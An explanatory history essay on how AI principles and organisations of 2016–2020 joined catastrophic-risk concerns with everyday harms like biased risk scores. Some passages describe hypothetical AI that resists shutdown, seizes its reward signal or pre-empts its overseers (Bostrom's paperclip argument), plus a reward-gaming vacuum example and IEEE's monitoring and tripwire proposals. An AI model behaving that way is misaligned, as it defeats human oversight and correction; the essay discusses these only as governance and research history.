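# How AI governance groups of 2016–2020 combined catastrophic and everyday harms, and what followed

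## What were the two sets of worries about AI, and what does it mean to combine them?

In the 2010s, some people who worried about artificial intelligence (AI) feared that future systems, far more capable than any that then existed, would escape human control and destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Others worried about software that courts, employers and police forces already used and that treated people unfairly. Between 2016 and 2020, a number of nonprofits, companies and standards bodies included both worries in lists of principles and in the programmes of new organisations. From 2023 on, governments and companies added frontier-safety institutions, meaning bodies and rules for managing severe risks from the most capable AI systems. Their founders had to decide how much of the earlier, wider agenda to keep.

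### The two worries in 2016

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, a study of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. The program was right 61 per cent of the time and erred about as often for black defendants as for white ones, but it more often overstated the risk for black defendants and understated it for white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 per cent of black defendants higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7 per cent of white defendants lower risk, compared with 28.0 per cent of black defendants.

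Such scores could lengthen people's time in prison. A Wisconsin judge saw the COMPAS scores of a man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools, then rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and sentenced him to two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that term without COMPAS.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis. A rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, attributed ProPublica's result to faulty statistics and found no proof that the tool itself was racially biased. Judging by ProPublica's own figures, the argument was hard to settle because a score can be about equally accurate for two groups while its mistakes hurt one of them more, and people disagree about which of those facts decides whether the score is fair.

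The other worry, that AI could cause a catastrophe, rested on argument rather than court records. Its best-known proponent was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) sets out his argument. Suppose someone builds a machine much cleverer than any human and gives it the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that it could make more by turning the whole Earth, including its inhabitants, into a factory. It also works out that its overseers would stop it if they could, so it has a reason to stop them first. Bostrom drew on two general claims. The first is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a cleverer machine need not be kinder. The second is that almost every goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The argument assumes a machine that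 single-mindedly maximises some quantity, and Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave that way.

A month after the COMPAS story, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, set the two worries against each other in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that talk of an existential threat had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, described her article as representative of one of two factions among AI experts.

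### The terms, and two labels that mislead

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A *catastrophic risk* is any risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or loss of control over AI, so the term includes existential risk. *Everyday harms* are the discrimination, loss of privacy and loss of work that come from AI in ordinary use. "Everyday" refers to where the harm arises, not its size, so an everyday harm can be severe. Two other terms describe machines that did not exist in 2016. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do, and a *superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

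*AI safety* and *AI ethics* are research communities. AI safety researchers work mainly on preventing severe accidents, misuse and loss of control, while AI ethics researchers study fairness, rights, accountability and power in the AI now in use. Members of each community mostly write papers with one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by vocabulary and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one community. Only 9.5 per cent of the papers used terms from both. Individuals are harder to classify, since 51 per cent of those with two or more papers in the set had used both vocabularies across their work. The data start in 2020, so they describe the two communities after the period in which many groups had tried to bring their subjects together.

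Writers at the time usually called the two sets of concerns "near-term" and "long-term". These are poor labels, and Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, explained why. They went through the definitions in circulation and found four separate questions tangled together:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: do the effects fall now or far in the future?
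- Certainty: is the problem well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

The answers need not match. Software that judges defendants today might entrench inequality for generations, so a present capability could have a distant impact. A catastrophic risk also need not involve superintelligence. In *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative gave the example of machine learning in critical infrastructure, where accidents could cause huge loss of life.

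Unclear labels also led to confused arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who in 2016 answered Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem at the time was important and could achieve anything.

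### Where the two communities came from

Worry about runaway machines is the older of the two. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". This remained speculation for decades, and Burden et al. date more rigorous work from the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a safe advanced AI. The institute later shifted its focus to the dangers of AI, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

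His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden et al. think this publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. The book's influence is uncertain because deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, had been producing startling results since 2012 and would have drawn attention to AI's future anyway. Much of the new community came from the same intellectual background. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies its foundations as the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now).

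Fairness research developed in response to software already on the market. On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The programme, NIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, described "growing anxieties" about machine learning in employment, healthcare, education and policing, and cited a White House review that had found harms from big data beyond the loss of privacy. Cathy O'Neil, who had left a job in industry in 2011 to write a book on such questions, attended. In a blog post, mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), she recalled that when she started, as far as she knew, nobody else was thinking about the subject. Now the workshop had brought together lawyers, computer scientists and policy people.

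The workshop and several like it led to the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*), which first met in New York in February 2018. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) analysed the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness crowded out wider questions of AI policy and governance. Crawford and others had taken up some of those questions in their 2016 *AI Now Report* on the social and economic implications of AI. The report went to the White House science office, according to Crawford's list of publications.

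### The open letter of January 2015

Three weeks after the Montreal workshop, a different group met in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit whose stated purpose was to reduce existential risks, hosted the meeting, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded it (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*). The meeting produced an open letter, the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

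The letter is short and mild. It asks for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but it mentions neither extinction nor discrimination. Its mildness allowed people who agreed on little else to sign it, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky as well as Etzioni, Yann LeCun of Facebook and the three founders of DeepMind. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge counted over 70 signatories on 11 January (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015), and the total later passed 8,000.

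The substance was in an attached document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Its short-term half begins with the economy: which jobs will machines take, in what order, and what should governments do for people who lose them? Then come law and ethics, with questions about liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the duties of computer scientists. The last part of this half is technical and has four headings, each with a plain gloss:

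- Verification: how to prove that a system meets its specification.
- Validity: how to make sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted.
- Security: how to keep outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

The long-term half applies the same four headings to machines that might outperform people at most mental work. On the technical side, the document joined the two sets of worries by treating them as easy and hard versions of one problem. Under validity, for instance, the short-term example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its own container and cleans up the same dirt again. The long-term example is a highly capable system that seizes control of its own reward signal. Under control, the short-term question is how a car should return control to its driver,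 and the long-term question is how to build a system that will not resist being switched off. The document justifies spending on such remote problems by comparing them to house fires, which are worth insuring against as long as the chance of one is not negligible.

The continuity is persuasive for engineering faults, where a system does the wrong thing because its designer asked for it. It is much less persuasive for the other everyday harms. Economics, law and privacy fill much of the short-term half but have no headings of their own in the long-term half. Biased algorithms are missing altogether, although the fairness workshop had met only six weeks before the document's date of 23 January. Race and gender appear once, in a remark that the income gap from automation may fall along those lines. So the everyday harms on this early joint list were the ones that AI researchers, economists and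 students of existential risk had thought of.

Even so, some people called the agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) "vigorously" contested in the published version.

### Four ways to combine them

*Bundling* here means putting catastrophic risk and everyday harms under one text, organisation, budget or label. These four kinds of bundling require very different amounts of effort.

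The easiest way to combine the two sets of worries is to use an umbrella word. "Beneficial" and "responsible" leave room for both sets without committing the speaker to either, which is why thousands of people could sign the 2015 letter. Writing a list of *ethics principles*, meaning short, non-binding values or commitments for the development and use of AI, takes more work because somebody has to write the harms down. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 are an example. An organisation can combine the worries by including both in its mission or hiring people for both. Some of these organisations, such as the Partnership on AI, were *multi-stakeholder bodies*, whose members are companies, researchers and civil society groups. Finally, a funder can pay for both kinds of work from one budget. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Musk gave $10 million on 15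 January 2015 for research grants to carry out the letter's call, so a single donation supported a list of topics ranging from unemployment to superintelligence.

Any of the four can exist without the others. A foundation may support fairness research and safety research through separate grantees who have no shared document and never meet. More commonly, a group lists a risk and never works on it. The list is then good evidence of what its signatories would endorse, but to learn what they did, one has to look at staff, publications and grants. Sometimes the gap is innocent, because a small organisation cannot do everything it cares about. In other cases, critics suspect *ethics washing*, the use of ethical language or membership to look responsible or delay regulation without changing conduct.

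The main events of these years are below. Several dates come from the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, which covers the safety community more closely than the ethics community.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference, open letter and Musk's $10 million gift | Stop Killer Robots |
| 2015 | OpenAI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence begin work | Timelines Wiki |
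| May 2016 | Investigation of COMPAS risk scores | ProPublica |
| June 2016 | Crawford's article on discrimination and existential threats | New York Times |
| 2016 | Partnership on AI starts; Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, makes AI safety a focus area | Timelines Wiki |
| 2017 | Asilomar conference and AI principles | Timelines Wiki |
| February 2018 | First conference on fairness, accountability and transparency | FAT* Conference |
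| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology opens; OpenAI at first holds back its full GPT-2 language model | Timelines Wiki |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a much larger language model | Timelines Wiki |

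## How did the ethics principles put both sets of harms in one text?

Between December 2016 and May 2019, nonprofits, companies, standards bodies and governments published lists of AI principles. They had to decide how to name each harm, where to put it and what people should do about it. Some lists included superintelligence, but most did not. Two groups, one working for the engineers' association IEEE and one advising the European Commission, gave it more space in their drafts than in their final texts.

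### How a conference agreed on the Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the open letter of 2015, held a second conference, at Asilomar on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for splicing genes. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) explains that the name Asilomar has since stood for scientists who regulate themselves before a government regulates them.

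The organisers of the Asilomar conference deliberately set a wide agenda. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that he had tried to decline because he knew nothing about programming, but the organisers assured him that they wanted people from many fields to discuss risks "ranging from technological unemployment to drones to superintelligence". He shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. Many existential risk researchers attended. All three founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave talks or sat on panels, CSER (2017) reported, and colleagues from Bostrom's institute at Oxford came too. Yann LeCun of Facebook also attended and had a public exchange with a panel on technical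 safety, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *February 2017 Newsletter* (MIRI, 2017).

The organisers began work on the principles before the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it, and condensed that list where the opinions overlapped. They then surveyed the people they had invited and heavily revised the list in response. At the conference, small groups improved some principles, added others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version of each principle. Each of the 23 principles in the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

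Such a threshold lets any group larger than a tenth of the participants block a sentence. Sceptics could have blocked a statement that superintelligence was coming, for example, and no such statement appears. Participants judged each principle separately, so nobody had to weigh a privacy principle against one on extinction or say which deserved more money. The procedure was good for finding sentences that most participants could accept, but the organisers could learn very little about priorities from it.

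The 90 per cent figure measures agreement only among people the institute had chosen to invite. The institute's account gives no tally for individual principles and does not list the proposals that fell short. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, thought the exercise was unusually hard because it meant setting standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity", as he told Gizmodo in a remark reproduced in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

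### What the Asilomar wording asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come under three headings: five principles under "Research Issues", thirteen under "Ethics and Values" and five under "Longer-term Issues". These are the passages that matter most for the combination of harms:

- Privacy (Principles 12 and 13): people should have a right to access, manage and control the data they generate, and the use of AI on personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty".
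- Shared prosperity (Principle 15): the wealth that AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity".
- Catastrophic or existential risks (Principle 21): these "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".
- Superintelligence (Principle 23): people should develop it only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

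The headings put privacy and extinction in different parts of the list, but the division is not strict. Principle 10, on giving highly autonomous systems goals that match human values, addresses the central concern of AI safety researchers, and it is listed among the ethics principles, two places above personal privacy. Principle 16, on human control, is also among the ethics principles. A reader who skipped the last five principles would still find much of the case for worrying about advanced AI.

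The principles use stronger language for the remote and disputed risks than for most other issues. Nearly all of them use "should", and only three use "must". One of the three covers liberty and personal data. The other two are listed under "Longer-term Issues". One of these covers catastrophic or existential risks, and the other, Principle 22, requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves.

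The strong verb commits signatories to less than it seems to. Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose one signatory thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing all eight billion people, and another thinks the chance is one in a million. The expected toll is 800 million deaths for the first and 8,000 for the second, so the first is committing to an emergency programme and the second to something closer to road safety. Both can sign in good faith. They agree on how to reason about catastrophe once they have a probability, but each can still choose their own probability, which was what they disagreed about. The principle also doesn't specify who has to do the planning.

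The list omits discrimination, as the 2015 research agenda did. The word "fair" appears once, in a question about updating legal systems, and "bias" does not appear at all. Principle 8 comes closest to the COMPAS dispute, which had begun eight months earlier. It requires any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision to provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. A vendor might meet that standard by showing how it calculates its scores, even if the scores still overstated the risk for black defendants more often than for white ones.

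Blue and Hogan find the principles vague in other places. They ask what a "healthy" exchange between researchers and policy-makers would be, and how AI is to benefit as many people as possible in an unequal world. They also point out that the right to personal data covers the data people generate but not the data others collect about them. That criticism is fair if the privacy principle is read alone, but the next principle, on liberty, applies to personal data of any origin. More broadly, they argue that the list assumes superintelligence will come. Some of the wording supports them, since the drafters set conditions for developing superintelligence and never asked whether anyone should. But the drafters took no position on whether superintelligence is feasible or when it might arrive. In Principle 19 they only warn against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities",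 because there is no consensus.

Two computer scientists who both signed that principle read it in opposite ways. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist but objected to what he took it to imply, that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought this "a distraction" from nearer problems and worried far more about job loss, and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill, than about a machine deciding to kill by itself. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted to go further. He argued that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as it can, just as cryptographers routinely prepare for the worst case. The Future of Life Institute published both comments beside the principles, along with one from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who saw a causal link between the two sets of harms. He argued that fewer people would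 use AI recklessly or for malicious personal gain in a more equal society, so sharing its benefits was "very central to the safety question".

People could therefore take from the list what they came for. MIRI recommended the principles to its readers for their cautions on arms races and misaligned values, while an IBM vice-president picked out personal privacy. By 2023 the signatories numbered 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, according to the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution that copied the principles out. When the Future of Life Institute called that year for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, its letter quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance. (Another conference at Asilomar issued *The Asilomar Principles for Governing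 AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026). They are a separate text with a much narrower subject.)

### IEEE's chapter on superintelligence

A few weeks earlier, on 13 December 2016, IEEE, the world's largest technical professional association and an important developer of technical standards, had released a long draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for public comment. More than a hundred experts had written it in committees, each responsible for one chapter. One of the eight chapters was on the "safety and beneficence" of AGI and artificial superintelligence. It ran to seven pages, compared with twelve each for personal data and autonomous weapons and nine for economic and humanitarian issues. Biased data and algorithms came up in the chapter on building human values into machines.

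Organisationally, this combined the two sets of harms more fully than Asilomar had. Superintelligence had a committee, a page allowance and the same format as every other topic: an issue, background and a "candidate recommendation" that the public could then criticise. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the committee, according to a later IEEE edition, so the AI safety community had in effect written its own chapter.

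The chapter starts from the same worry as Bostrom's paperclip story, that a badly specified goal does more damage when a more capable system pursues it. The committee then warned that safety might be hard to add late in development. It compared this problem to one in the programming language C, whose designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character because that used less memory than recording the text's length. This made C programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, which were still among the most common and damaging attacks decades later.

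The committee's requests to developers were much more concrete than anything in the Asilomar list. It asked research teams to build systems that are "safe by design", meaning that monitors, tripwires and sealed test environments serve as a backup that nobody needs if all goes to plan. A system fails that test if it has strong reasons to manipulate its operators and is held back only by limits on what it can do. The committee also wanted systems to help their operators shut them down, or at least not resist. It asked organisations to set up boards of impartial experts to follow each relevant project from its start, with a preset list of events that trigger a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, improving itself rapidly or resisting correction.

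The committee never used the words "extinction" or "existential". It compared the possible effects of advanced AI to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions and wrote that a good outcome was "by no means guaranteed". It took its closing norm from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose "common good principle" is that people should develop superintelligence only if it benefits everyone and serves widely held ethical ideals. A few weeks later, Asilomar Principle 23 slightly rearranged Bostrom's sentence and added a clause about states and organisations. Both texts drew on Bostrom, so they are not independent evidence of agreement on superintelligence. Where the chairs worked may explain the shared source.

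IEEE received more than two hundred pages of comments. The second draft, in December 2017, still covered AGI but in a more sceptical tone. In the summary, IEEE headed the passage "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence" and now prefaced the claim that unintended behaviour grows more dangerous as systems approach AGI with "according to some theories". It also grouped AGI with autonomous weapons, emotion-sensing machines and mixed reality as "Future Technology Concerns", while privacy appeared much earlier, among the objectives. This grouping by date was not quite accurate, since the summary also mentions that some systems already used rudimentary synthetic emotions.

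The First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, has eleven chapters but no longer includes one on AGI. IEEE explained in the acknowledgements that three committees' chapters were missing "for timing reasons" and that it might still publish them, in that work or elsewhere, once they had passed review. Those chapters covered AGI and superintelligence, autonomous weapons, and extended reality (previously called mixed reality).

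That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. IEEE had planned votes to turn every candidate recommendation into a firm one by 2019, which would have been slow work for committees with contested subjects. Extended reality is also absent, which counts against the idea that IEEE simply wanted to drop frightening topics. But the review criteria IEEE describes at the back of the same book went beyond dates. Reviewers considered how mature a chapter was, whether it agreed with IEEE's policy statements, and whether it left IEEE neutral in areas where the association might later become active. A chapter on weapons could easily fail the neutrality test, and a chapter on superintelligence could fail the maturity test. IEEE did not say that either had, so a rejection on substance remains a guess.

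The omission mattered because IEEE used its committees' ideas to start projects for formal standards, which companies can adopt and certify. The overview of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* lists fourteen such projects. It credits the committee on personal data with inspiring four, on subjects such as the data of children and employees, several other committees with one each, and the AGI committee with none. There were also projects on fail-safe design for autonomous systems and on algorithmic bias, but neither came from a named committee. Under its renewed programme, agreed in 2023, the association promises standards for generative AI and a community of "AI Safety Champions", but IEEE lists no separate work on AGI among its focus areas.

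### Company codes

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association in Washington, issued industry's first joint statement of this period in October 2017. Its members promised to design AI responsibly, reduce bias in data and help workers whose jobs change. They also wrote that developers of autonomous systems must include safeguards that keep the systems under human control and suit the setting where each one operates. The word "must" is firm, and human control is central to AI safety, but tying the safeguards to the setting makes this a rule of ordinary product safety. Nothing in the text concerns AGI or catastrophe. The council also urged governments to be cautious about new laws, regulations and taxes that might hold AI back.

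Two companies then published principles within two months of each other, with little overlap in what they covered. OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is about AGI, which the company defined as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other project that shared its values and concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

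The Charter is the only text compared here in which a named party promises to act against its own commercial interest to lower a catastrophic risk. The promise would be hard to enforce because OpenAI itself would judge which rivals shared its values and how close they were to building AGI. The Charter barely covers everyday harms. It has no commitments on bias, privacy or unemployment, and it addresses them, if at all, through promises to spread the benefits of AGI widely and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. OpenAI acknowledged that AI would have broad effects on society before AGI but did not say what they might be.

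Google's principles of June 2018 have nearly the opposite emphasis. They followed employee protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The seven objectives include avoiding unfair bias, being accountable to people and building privacy into products. They do not mention AGI, the AI safety research community's main scenario. The objective on safety comes closest, with Google promising to make its systems "appropriately cautious" and to follow best practice from that community's research.

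Google also named four kinds of technology that it would not pursue: those likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. These written exclusions lasted less than seven years, until February 2025, when Google replaced the text with three broader commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The new version still mentions unfair bias, privacy, human rights and human oversight, but it no longer lists excluded technologies.

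### Montreal, Beijing, the OECD and the European Union

The Montreal Declaration of December 2018 originated in almost the opposite way to the Asilomar principles. The Université de Montréal consulted hundreds of citizens as well as experts and interest groups, and Bengio, who had signed the Asilomar principles, was among the academics who led the work. The declaration's ten principles emphasize privacy, equity, democratic participation and the environment, and none covers superintelligence or extinction.

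The Montreal Declaration addresses severe misuse in its principle of prudence, under which it is prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when its misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. The Asilomar principles instead match effort to a risk's "expected impact", so even a small chance of an enormous disaster can call for a large effort. Because the Montreal rule applies only when disaster is likely, it leaves out the improbable catastrophes that worried Bostrom and his colleagues. Both approaches are reasonable, but they lead to very different agendas.

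The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its recommendation on AI in May 2019, and 42 governments signed up to it. They named privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights among the values AI should respect, and agreed to help workers through changes in the labour market. They also wrote that AI systems should work properly under normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". A catastrophe would certainly count as unreasonable, but the text gives no indication that some AI researchers expected one. In 2024 the governments added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

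Three days after the OECD issued its principles, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued the Beijing AI Principles with leading universities, research institutes and companies. The fifteen short principles cover bias, privacy, consent and employment. The last, called "Long-term Planning", is much more explicit than the OECD text because it names AGI and superintelligence. Its recommendations are mild: continuous research on the potential risks of both "should be encouraged", and people should consider strategic designs that would keep AI beneficial. Other principles call on developers to control risks and on everyone to avoid a malicious race.

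The bargaining is easiest to see in the draft ethics guidelines of December 2018, written by 52 experts whom the European Commission had appointed from companies, universities and civil society. The draft listed five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, mass scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". Examples of the last were machines with subjective experience, artificial moral agents and an AGI that improves itself without supervision. These seemed very distant to the group, but potentially serious enough to keep in view. The group also admitted that its members could not agree on how far the five areas raised concern, and asked the public to comment.

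The final guidelines of April 2019 kept all five headings. The longer-term passage still gave the possible size of the harm as the reason for attention and called for "regular assessments". But its examples had moved to a footnote, where the group added that many people considered such developments unrealistic. Some members had wanted red lines, meaning uses that Europe would rule out altogether. The published text listed "concerns" instead, a change that one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly attacked. This softened the treatment of present and near-future uses, such as citizen scoring and weapons, as well as superintelligence. For everyday harms, the guidelines also included a list of questions that companies could use to assess their systems for bias, privacy and accountability, while for long-term concerns they promised only further assessment.

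### Headings, verbs and duties compared

Ethics principles that named AGI or superintelligence usually covered it separately. The Asilomar Principles put it under their last heading, IEEE's first draft gave it a separate chapter, the Beijing Principles addressed it in their last principle, and the EU guidelines listed it last among their concerns. This made agreement easier because sceptics could accept the rest of the text and treat that item as somebody else's problem. It also made the item easy to remove, as IEEE later did with its chapter. The exception is the OpenAI Charter, which is built entirely around AGI.

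Only some of the texts used softer verbs for distant risks. Beijing's drafters encouraged research, the European experts called for assessments, and IEEE's second draft advised taking care. But the Asilomar list used some of its strongest verbs for catastrophic risk, and IEEE's first draft gave developers detailed instructions. The difference probably comes from who wrote each text. The language was firm where people from the AI safety community organised the drafting or chaired the committee, and weaker where they had to write with sceptics or where a large institution had to endorse the result. Asilomar does not fit perfectly, since sceptics had votes there too. With so few texts, this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

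Hardly any of it bound anyone. The table summarises the duties, all of them voluntary when published.

| Text | Date | Author | Everyday harms named | Catastrophic risk named | Duty created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically Aligned Design, version 1 | December 2016 | IEEE | Bias, loss of privacy, job disruption | AGI and superintelligence, in a chapter of their own | Candidate recommendations: safe design, review boards |
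| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Loss of privacy, unequal prosperity, opaque court decisions | Catastrophic or existential risks; superintelligence | Plan and mitigate in line with expected impact |
| AI Policy Principles | October 2017 | Information Technology Industry Council | Bias, job disruption | None; human control of autonomous systems | Safeguards suited to the setting |
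| Ethically Aligned Design, version 2 | December 2017 | IEEE | Discrimination, loss of privacy, loss of skills | "Alleged" AGI and superintelligence | Take care over how different designs behave |
| Charter | April 2018 | OpenAI | None specifically | Unsafe AGI and a race to build it | Do safety research; assist a rival that is close to AGI |
| AI Principles | June 2018 | Google | Unfair bias, loss of privacy, abusive surveillance | None | Four excluded kinds of technology, dropped in 2025 |
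| Montreal Declaration | December 2018 | Université de Montréal | Discrimination, loss of privacy, inequality | None; probable misuse that endangers public safety | Restrict access to the algorithm |
| Draft ethics guidelines | December 2018 | EU expert group | Discrimination, tracking, citizen scoring | Self-improving AGI, in the main text | Keep long-term concerns in view |
| Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition | 2019 | IEEE | Discrimination, loss of privacy, economic harm | None; chapter omitted | Guard against misuse and risks in operation |
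| Final ethics guidelines | April 2019 | EU expert group | Discrimination, tracking, citizen scoring | AGI and superintelligence, in a footnote | Assess long-term concerns regularly |
| Recommendation on AI | May 2019 | OECD | Discrimination, loss of privacy, job disruption | None | Avoid unreasonable safety risk |
| Beijing AI Principles | May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and partners | Bias, loss of privacy, job disruption | Potential risks of AGI and superintelligence | Encourage continuous research |

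## How did organisations build both sets of harms into their work?

Organisations soon have to set priorities because they must choose projects and hire people for them, whereas people drafting a list of principles can settle a disagreement with wording that everyone accepts. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, is a useful case because its members came to include technology companies, civil liberties groups and institutes that study existential risk. Research centres at Cambridge and Oxford and the AI company DeepMind arranged their work differently. The AI Now Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are useful comparisons because each kept to one set of harms.

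### The Partnership's founders and board

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. Google took part with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014. The co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Suleyman (2016) explained in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* that they wanted a forum to openly discuss AI's benefits and challenges, and fewer barriers between the companies' research teams.

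According to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, Horvitz organised a study in 2009 of how likely superintelligence was, while he was president of the main American association of AI researchers. But the problems he gave Xconomy as examples in 2016 were all more immediate. They included software that picks up hidden biases from its training data and a hospital program that rates a patient as high-risk but cannot show the doctor the reasons.

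Outsiders saw the new partnership differently. Conn (2016), writing for the Future of Life Institute, headlined the news *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*. Parloff (2016), in the Fortune article *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought the companies were trying at least partly to calm the public. He described some fears as rational, such as job loss, and others as irrational or at least premature, such as robots ruling the earth.

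The founders planned a board of ten, with one seat for each of the five companies and the rest for people from universities and nonprofits. Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017, when the Partnership also named six independent directors, whom TechNewsWorld listed in *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*:

- Dario Amodei, OpenAI
- Jason Furman, an economist at the Peterson Institute
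- Subbarao Kambhampati, president of the AI researchers' association
- Carol Rose, American Civil Liberties Union
- Deirdre Mulligan, University of California, Berkeley
- Eric Sears, MacArthur Foundation

Only Amodei had an obvious background in AI safety. *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (Nextgov, 2017) noted that he had researched it at Google Brain. Civil liberties, privacy law and labour economics were better represented. Amodei's employer was then a nonprofit, but it built AI, so the independent half of the board was not wholly independent of AI developers.

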